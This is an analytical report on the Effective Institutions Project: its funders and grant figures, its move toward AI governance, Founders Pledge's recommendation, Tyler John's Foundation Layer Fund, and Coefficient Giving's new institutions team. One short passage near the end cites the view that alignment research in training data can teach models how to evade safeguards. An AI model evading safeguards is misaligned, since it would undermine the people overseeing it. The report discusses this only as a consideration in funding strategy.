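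The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a larger sum for EIP, $378,000, of which $358,000 was a matching pledge that EIP could collect only by raising money elsewhere. The fund's example matching rates range from $0.50 to $3 for each dollar raised, so EIP would need between about $119,000 and $716,000 from other donors to claim the full pledge. The remaining $20,000, which EIP had already received as an advance, did not have that condition.

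| Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packard Foundation, through Nine Muses | 2022 | $300,000 over 18 months | Building up the organisation |
| Hewlett Foundation | April 2024 | $350,000 over 12 months | Revitalizing American Governance |
| Packard Foundation | 2024 | $150,000 over 12 months | Revitalizing American Governance |
| Open Philanthropy | September 2024 | $400,000 over two years | AI governance |
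| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $210,000 | General support |
| Packard Foundation | 2025 | $150,000 over 12 months | General support |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $20,000, plus up to $358,000 in matching funds | General support |

Excluding the matching pledge, these grants total $1.58 million, and 60 per cent of that came from Packard and Hewlett, mainstream foundations with no particular tie to EA. That supports EIP's claim to have ties to both EA and mainstream philanthropy. The share may have changed since, because by March 2025 EIP had also secured a multi-year commitment of at least $1 million, larger than any grant in the table, from a funder it did not name.

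A few evaluators accounted for nearly all the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for EIP. The fund divides its evaluators into a main group of six and two specialist groups of three, one concerned with freedom and one with fairness. In 2024 the freedom group recommended the whole $145,000. In 2025 it recommended $356,000 of the $378,000, and the main group recommended the other $22,000. The main group's low figure doesn't necessarily reflect a low opinion of EIP, since each evaluator has limited money to allocate and may expect a colleague to support an applicant.

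The four grants from 2024 total $1.11 million, about two-thirds of that year's revenue. The rest must have come from other donors, or from grants awarded earlier or later than the accounts suggest. Few of those donors were probably members of the public, since EIP's appeal for core funding on Every.org shows nine supporters.

EIP had revenue of $1.7 million in 2024 and spent $728,000. The surplus of nearly $1 million was more than a year's spending at that rate, but part of it may be money for work in 2025 and 2026, because American charities generally record a firm multi-year grant in full when a funder commits to it. EIP was also still seeking donations. Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* includes a message to donors, apparently from 2024, in which EIP wrote that commitments over the next few months would largely determine how many people it could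 hire.

### Revitalizing American Governance

Hewlett and Packard together gave $500,000 for a project called Revitalizing American Governance. Their grant descriptions add little to the name. Packard files its share under democracy, rights and governance, and Hewlett describes the aim as revitalising American governance. In the 2025 job advertisement, EIP wrote that it had worked with the two foundations to "scout new grantmaking opportunities and program strategies" for reforming the US federal government. The advertisement does not name the project, but the partners and the subject match.

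If that is the same work, Revitalizing American Governance was mainly a service to the foundations. EIP looked for organisations and approaches they might fund, and the recipients would carry out the reforms. Such research can be valuable to a foundation entering a field it does not know well. Its value to the public depends on what Hewlett and Packard did with the advice and on events neither could control, such as the change of president during Hewlett's twelve-month period, which began in April 2024.

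In the message that Founders Pledge published, EIP said that most of its resources went to AI, yet the two governance grants equal more than two-thirds of everything it spent in 2024. Both can be true, since Hewlett's grant ran into 2025, EIP may have meant staff time rather than money, and the project may also have covered AI policy. Still, a donor who read only that message would have greatly underestimated how much of EIP's work in 2024 concerned American government.

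### Donors who are also clients

Hewlett and Packard both funded EIP and took its advice, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also had two relationships with it. The fund agreed to share its applications with EIP so that EIP could show them to other donors. EIP expected to recommend $5 million to $15 million in grants to those applicants in 2025, according to Granted AI's *Survival and Flourishing Fund AI Safety Grant*, a listing that reproduces the fund's announcements. EIP also applied to the fund that year, so it was competing for Tallinn's money with organisations whose proposals it was reading for other donors.

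The arrangement is useful because one application can reach several funders. It also gives EIP influence over organisations that compete with it, and a reason to stay on good terms with the fund. The announcements contain no sign that EIP misused this position. The usual safeguards are to disclose the tie and to exclude anyone with a stake from the decision.

Moss has had a similar role outside EIP, advising the Laidir Foundation on its philanthropy since January 2023, according to InfluenceWatch, which cites his LinkedIn profile. Such a post is unremarkable for someone who spent years as a consultant to foundations. It would be a conflict of interest if he had a say in whether Laidir funded EIP, but InfluenceWatch lists no grant from Laidir to EIP.

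### Growth in 2025 and 2026

By March 2025 EIP had the equivalent of about ten full-time employees and consultants and was looking for a managing director at $140,000 to $180,000 a year. Even at an average of $90,000, ten full-time posts would cost more than EIP spent in all of 2024, so the organisation was growing fast. The new director would spend 40 per cent of their time leading projects, 30 per cent managing the team, and the rest on operations and relations with donors and partners. EIP planned to hire someone under the director that autumn to handle most routine operations.

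In the advertisement, EIP also listed its achievements since its launch. It had coordinated funding for two organisations that it said played "instrumental roles" in passing the first major AI law in the Western world, presumably the European Union's AI Act. It had run four workshops for dozens of funders who together gave hundreds of millions of dollars to AI-related work. It also claimed it had helped improve safety practices at a major AI company, through more investment and better internal integration, and pioneered a way of estimating institutions' effects on wellbeing.

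The advertisement lists no failures, which is unsurprising because it was meant to attract applicants, but the successes it lists are hard to assess. EIP did not name the two organisations or the AI company, and the hundreds of millions measure how rich the workshops' guests were, not how much their giving changed. EIP also gave no estimate, even a rough one, of how much its involvement mattered to the AI law or the company, although its own specific-strategy model calls for such estimates.

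The forecasts are easier to check in principle. EIP expected to oversee at least $40 million in grantmaking over the following two years, on AI governance, peace and security, global health and democracy. Little of this money would pass through EIP's own accounts, so to tell whether it met the target, outsiders would need a list of the grants and an account of EIP's part in each. EIP also hoped to add climate, global development and animal welfare by the end of 2025. Career advice, which was half of the plan in 2022 and 2023, no longer appeared in the description of its work.

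EIP was recruiting again at the start of 2026. In its notice *Intern*, which had an application deadline of 25 January, EIP offered $20 an hour for work between May and September. Interns would follow developments at key institutions, contribute to publications, talk to experts, organise events and track funding opportunities. EIP gave AI governance and US democracy as examples of its core issues, and asked for some knowledge of the institutions it studies, "especially the US Government". The notice does not mention any of the three subjects that EIP had planned to add in 2025. By then, EIP's staff included Tyler John, a senior AI programme officer who manages a separate fund for AI grants.

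## The move toward AI

In 2024 EIP told donors that AI governance had been "a core focus for the organization since its founding in 2021" and now received most of its resources. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that helps entrepreneurs decide where to give, published the message alongside its recommendation of EIP. EIP was asking for money to hire more people, so it had a reason to stress its experience. Its earlier publications suggest that AI became its main subject in 2023 or 2024.

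### Dating the change

In their December 2020 announcement, the founders treated AI safety as a separate, better-established cause. The worked examples in EIP's August 2021 framework (Zürich's aid vote and the US Food and Drug Administration) had little to do with AI. AI companies came near the top of the March 2022 ranking, which gave EIP a reason to work on AI, but bodies such as the US Congress also ranked near the top.

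EIP kept this wide scope for at least another year. In December 2022, *Introducing the Effective Institutions Project Innovation Fund* described the fund's purpose as making important institutions more likely to "take actions that benefit the world", whatever the subject. EIP's March 2023 advertisement for a chief of staff was just as broad.

EIP's earliest known publication devoted to AI is *A Funder's Guide to AI Governance*, from September 2023. InfluenceWatch used the guide as a source that month, but its profile describes a group concerned with institutional decisions in general and does not present AI as a speciality. EIP's later message on Founders Pledge's website mentions grants that donors were planning for 2024 and fundraising for 2025, so EIP probably wrote it in 2024. AI therefore seems to have become the largest part of EIP's work between spring 2023 and some point in 2024.

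The phrase "a core focus" allows for others. EIP could fairly have called AI companies one of its main interests from March 2022, but there is little evidence for this in 2021. It never dropped its other work, and US democracy was still among its core issues in early 2026.

EIP's message also helps explain the timing. EIP wrote that generative AI had matched or overtaken people in several fields within a year, and that the world's institutions were "sitting up and taking notice", though many did not know what to do. Under EIP's model, the stakes at AI companies and in governments already looked enormous in 2022. By 2023 those institutions were also looking for advice, which made them easier to influence.

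### Moss's reasons

Moss's public comments deal more with how to choose priorities than with which AI policies to adopt. On the EA Forum, he asked another user to explain the practical difference between proposals to "slow down AI in general" and proposals for a pause. The difference matters when drafting a policy, because a pause needs a starting date, a rule about which systems it covers and a condition for ending it, whereas almost anything that raises developers' costs could slow AI down. Moss did not say which he preferred, or whether he supported either.

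Moss said more about cost-effectiveness in another comment, where he wrote that EIP's rough calculations showed that preventing global catastrophes was "tough to beat", even counting only the benefits of the next ten years. Many people in EA assume that global health is the most cost-effective cause over such a short period. Moss thought they had misremembered a narrower finding, that a respected charity evaluator had chosen global health from among the causes with highly developed evidence. He argued that if donors do not insist on a guaranteed minimum of good, many other projects compete with bed nets on expected value. He added that this holds only for people who are comfortable with very uncertain estimates, and that EIP had not yet included animal welfare. He appears to have written both comments after March 2023, judging by their place in his list of contributions.

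Suppose that a $1 million grant lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people by one in a million. The grant saves 800 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each, which is less than the few thousand dollars per life usually estimated for the best malaria charities. If the grant lowers the chance by only one in 100 million, the cost rises to $125,000 per life. No study could establish which of these reductions is closer to the truth. So Moss's argument shows that preventing catastrophes might save lives for less money than malaria charities do, but it doesn't show that any particular grant would.

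The argument applies as much to pandemics and nuclear war as to AI. To justify focusing on AI, EIP must also claim that AI is unusually dangerous or unusually neglected, and its 2022 ranking took its figures for AI risk from a database of other people's estimates. Still, the argument suits an adviser to mainstream foundations, because it requires them only to accept long odds, not to care about people thousands of years from now.

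EIP expects many of the laws, regulations and norms that will govern AI for decades to take shape within a few years. If that is right, a foundation that spends three years studying the subject may be too late to influence them.

### Working on AI through donors

EIP wants technology companies, governments and multilateral bodies to prepare for both today's AI and transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. It also wants them to give society time to agree on how to develop and use the technology. According to Founders Pledge, EIP commissions reports on how particular bodies, such as the US National Security Council, could respond better to AI. It also publishes proposals for reform, some of them by credible insiders, and puts AI companies in touch with safety researchers.

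Much of the rest is for donors, starting with the *Funder's Guide*. Academics may have contributed to the guide, since InfluenceWatch cites it when saying that EIP's working group has included members from Harvard and the University of Chicago. The title shows that EIP wanted to reach donors first, who could then pay others to work on companies and governments.

EIP then ran a workshop for AI funders with Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit research group. EIP described its purpose as "collective sense-making and strategic clarity", meaning that funders compared their views of where AI was heading and worked out what to do about it. The participants planned to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars for AI research and advocacy in 2024.

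Sums like that explain the appeal of advising donors. If the participants had $300 million to give and the workshop improved the use of 1 per cent of it, EIP would have influenced $3 million, about four times what it spent in 2024. But funders who attend such a workshop are already thinking hard about AI, and some would have reached the same decisions without it. To estimate the workshop's effect, EIP would have to ask them beforehand what they intended to fund and check afterwards what they funded.

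EIP agreed with Forward Global, a network of philanthropists, to design and lead six sessions over a year for donors interested in AI. This series probably suited newcomers better than the workshop, whose participants already had large AI budgets. EIP's stated aims include increasing the money available for AI and improving how donors spend it, and new donors are the most likely source of an increase.

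EIP also commissioned research on how the 2024 elections might affect US AI policy for the rest of the decade. Donors needed this because a foundation that funds several years of work with a federal agency risks losing its investment if a new administration closes the agency's programme or changes its purpose.

In the most ambitious part of the programme, EIP is trying to unite what it calls "factions" in AI behind "common-sense responsible AI reforms". Some people in the field mainly want to stop harm that AI already does, such as discrimination by automated systems, while others worry most about future catastrophes. The two groups compete for money and political attention, although both might support measures such as outside audits of AI models.

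In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026), Caleb Watney, head of public policy at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives a good reason to seek broad support. He argues that when an idea becomes too closely tied to one faction, the other side often defines itself by opposing it, and one administration then guts the institutions that another has built. He recommends building enough support across parties that a new government will revise what it inherits instead of starting again. Watney is writing about political parties, but the same thing can happen between camps within AI policy. However, the members of a broad coalition may agree only on mild measures, and people who expect a catastrophe within a few years may not think those are worth the wait.

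### Founders Pledge's recommendation

*Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Tom Barnes, 2024) announced Founders Pledge's recommendation of EIP on 21 June 2024, alongside a 140-page technical report. According to Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, Barnes had worked on AI policy inside the British government earlier that year and concluded that governments were unprepared for the dangers ahead.

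His report favours four kinds of work, and Founders Pledge recommended four organisations to cover them. If the two lists are in the same order, it recommended the Centre for Long-Term Resilience to make the world more resilient, the Institute for Law and AI to improve government capacity, EIP to coordinate the major players, and FAR AI to do technical safety research.

One of Founders Pledge's two main arguments for EIP is that more institutions are becoming important to the future of AI. Better algorithms, leaked models and cheaper computing power allow more organisations to build or run powerful systems, and someone has to make sure those organisations understand the risks. This argument is in tension with EIP's 2022 ranking, in which ten institutions accounted for about 70 per cent of the potential benefit. If power over AI is spreading, a list of ten goes out of date quickly. An organisation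 that surveys many institutions becomes more useful, but it has many more to cover with the same small staff.

The other argument concerns EIP's contacts. As far as Founders Pledge knew, no other organisation was trying both to engage large mainstream donors on AI and to get the field's separate groups of funders talking to each other. This argument is the more persuasive one because EIP had already worked with Packard and Hewlett.

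Neither argument is evidence of results. Founders Pledge wrote that EIP "has the potential" to affect the decisions of major actors in AI and to build bridges between camps. It described EIP's methods and plans but gave no example of a company or government that had changed course because of them. Founders Pledge was also not a complete outsider, since InfluenceWatch, drawing on EIP's website, had listed it as one of EIP's partners in September 2023. The recommendation may still be right, but it is better read as an informed bet by people who knew EIP than as an independent evaluation of its record.

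The report argued that AI companies have an incentive to cut corners because the rest of society bears the costs, an assumption that matters for EIP's work. Matthew Barnett, a reader of Barnes's announcement, replied that AI developers would suffer from an existential catastrophe too, so it was unclear whether fully informed, rational developers would race dangerously at all. He thought the main problem was ignorance, because nobody can easily predict what widespread use of AI will do over several decades. He wrote that taxes or regulation would address bad incentives, whereas ignorance calls for more investigation.

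Barnett's argument underrates competition. A developer that expects its rivals to carry on gains little safety by stopping alone, and it gives up the profits. But he is right that ignorance and incentives are separate problems that need different remedies. EIP's workshops and research mainly address ignorance. Its coalition-building and the coordinating role that Founders Pledge recommended it for would do more to change incentives if they led to rules that bound every developer.

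### Tyler John and the Foundation Layer

EIP's AI work became more technical when Tyler John joined. He had previously led grantmaking on the governance of emerging technologies, especially AI, at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. His background fits EIP's original subject well. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Dr Tyler John*, he wrote his doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University on political philosophy and institutional design.

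Between the two jobs, John worked independently with a grant through Manifund, a platform where selected people recommend grants from money that others provide. Manifund kept some details of his plans private. The person who approved the grant argued that John's record at Longview justified funding some experimentation, since charities rarely pay even successful employees enough to take risks with their careers. The approver also welcomed the prospect of a large biosecurity prize, which John was apparently considering.

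In 2026 John published *The Foundation Layer*, a guide to philanthropic strategy for the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Two of its sections are called "The philanthropic solution to AI risk" and "The case for philanthropy", so John expects private donors to do more than fill gaps that governments leave. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, defends a similar view. According to the technology news site TNW, he argues that philanthropy can act before regulators do.

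John's fund at EIP is based on the guide. Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund* lists five areas for grants:

- **Alignment science**, to make AI follow instructions reliably.
- **Nonproliferation and verification technology**, to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading and to check whether countries comply with treaties.
- **Defensive technology**, to protect the world against pandemics that someone causes with the help of AI.
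- **Avoiding the concentration of power**, through audits of AI models, AI tools that help people coordinate, human oversight of advanced AI, and economic mechanism design, which is the design of rules that lead self-interested people to a good outcome.
- **Talent and infrastructure** for the other four.

This is very different from the Innovation Fund, which required every project to eventually lead an important institution to act differently. A better vaccine platform or a new method of training AI could do a lot of good without meeting that test. Of the five areas, the one about concentrated power is closest to EIP's original concerns, and verification technology matters mostly if governments agree to treaties. The Foundation Layer Fund therefore extends EIP's work beyond AI governance to funding the technology itself.

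Alignment science also revives an old problem with better forecasting, which helps an institution with harmful aims do more harm. An AI that reliably follows instructions will also follow harmful ones. The fund's work on concentrated power partly addresses this, since audits and human oversight could limit what any one person or company does with an obedient AI. The two areas belong together, because a donor who supported only alignment science could make the work on concentrated power harder.

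John has reportedly made about 100 grants totaling $70 million. EIP gives no such total for the Foundation Layer Fund, and the fund's donation page showed no supporters, although major donors are told to contact John directly. If the figures are correct, they more plausibly cover his whole career as a grantmaker and adviser, including his time at Longview, than this one fund.

### Specialism or breadth

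Max Daniel of the EA Infrastructure Fund, who had wanted people to specialise in one field, might have approved of EIP's turn to AI. EIP's staff can get to know a few companies and regulators well, but no team of ten can follow governments, health agencies and development banks worldwide. Donors' interest in AI also gives EIP an audience it lacked in 2021.

On the donation site Every.org, EIP describes itself as the only organisation in the world with "a holistic focus on institutions", and says this breadth puts it in a "unique position" to set priorities. An organisation whose staff and funders mostly work on AI has less reason to look for evidence that its next dollar would do more good in global health, and would find such evidence more awkward to act on.

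The wider EA movement has had the same debate. Some people think rapid progress in AI has made EA a legacy movement, and others want it to concentrate on older causes such as global health and animal welfare. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* argues that EA should instead make the transition to a society with AGI its mission, and work on much more than traditional AI safety. Its examples include the welfare of AI systems, AI's power to persuade, and the concentration of power among a few people. EIP has similarly made AI its main subject while taking a broad view of what AI might affect.

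Watney goes further and argues that AI is a reason to do general institutional work. He thinks good outcomes tend to come together because they depend on the same abilities. A government that can respond quickly to new cyber or biological threats is also more likely to speed up clinical trials for AI-designed drugs. Failures can also spread. Uncertainty about antitrust law, for example, could stop AI companies from cooperating on safety, and a scandal over one agency's use of AI could discredit the technology across government for years.

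He also doubts that anyone knows today which technical rules will be right in a few years. An institution that can revise its rules is therefore more useful than one that keeps enforcing outdated ones. For example, he writes that two or three years ago, AI safety researchers generally wanted to include alignment research in the text models first train on, so that models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is now that this research should be left out, because it can also teach models how to evade safeguards.

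If Watney is right, EIP's work on American government also contributes to AI governance, and the choice between breadth and AI is less stark than it seems. But nearly any reform might help a government deal with AI in some way, so EIP cannot use this argument to decide which reforms to put first.

EIP's relationships are a better reason for it to stay broad. Founders Pledge valued EIP for reaching mainstream donors, and EIP built some of those relationships through non-AI work. Packard, for example, supports EIP through its democracy programme. If EIP dropped that work, it could lose the contacts that distinguish it from other AI organisations.

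### Coefficient Giving's new team

By 2026 Coefficient Giving, a much larger organisation than EIP, was also working on institutions. Watney is building a team there to strengthen those that will have to manage the arrival of powerful AI. He wants them to be "wise", meaning they judge well under uncertainty and know what they do not know, and "capable", meaning they have the legal authority, money, staff and skill to carry out their decisions. Unlike EIP's framework, his has no separate test of how altruistic an institution's aims are. He leaves conflicts over values to the democratic process.

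His proposals are more specific than anything EIP offered in 2022. He would give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that assesses AI, about $84 million a year, which he thinks would be enough for it to carry out its part of the Trump administration's AI plan. He would also like to see:

- more staff and expertise for Congress, partly so that it can oversee the executive branch's own use of AI
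- independent organisations that audit AI companies
- a reserve of engineers with security clearances who can move between companies and government
- a laboratory that tests how far the strongest models can be pushed on dangerous tasks
- an investigator of AI accidents, like the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

Timing matters in Watney's plan as it does in EIP's. EIP expects a few decisive years, whereas Watney expects long periods of little change interrupted by sudden bursts after a shock. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, for example, led the United States to create NASA and the defence research agency DARPA within a year. Watney therefore wants proposals and draft laws ready before anyone knows what the next shock will be.

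Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* shows that the organisation already funded AI governance and field-building. With Watney's team, it can also look for institutional reforms itself and fund the best ones directly, so it needs EIP's research on the US government less. Coefficient Giving has also been one of EIP's funders, and its two-year grant of September 2024 was due to end in autumn 2026.

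EIP can still offer access to other people's money, and it wants to increase the funding available for AI. But Watney thinks the main shortage is likely to be "grantmakers and policy entrepreneurs" with enough judgement and ambition to build new institutions. EIP's early plans for career advice might have helped with that shortage.

The source of the money may matter more than the amount. TNW points out that funding for AI safety comes from the same handful of AI companies, whether as founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate grants. Organisations that depend on it could lose income when those companies do badly, and may hesitate to criticise them. Foundations like Hewlett and Packard, whose endowments date from an earlier generation of technology, could make the field less dependent on AI companies. Coefficient Giving cannot easily provide that independence itself, so EIP could be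 useful if it can persuade such foundations to fund work on AI.
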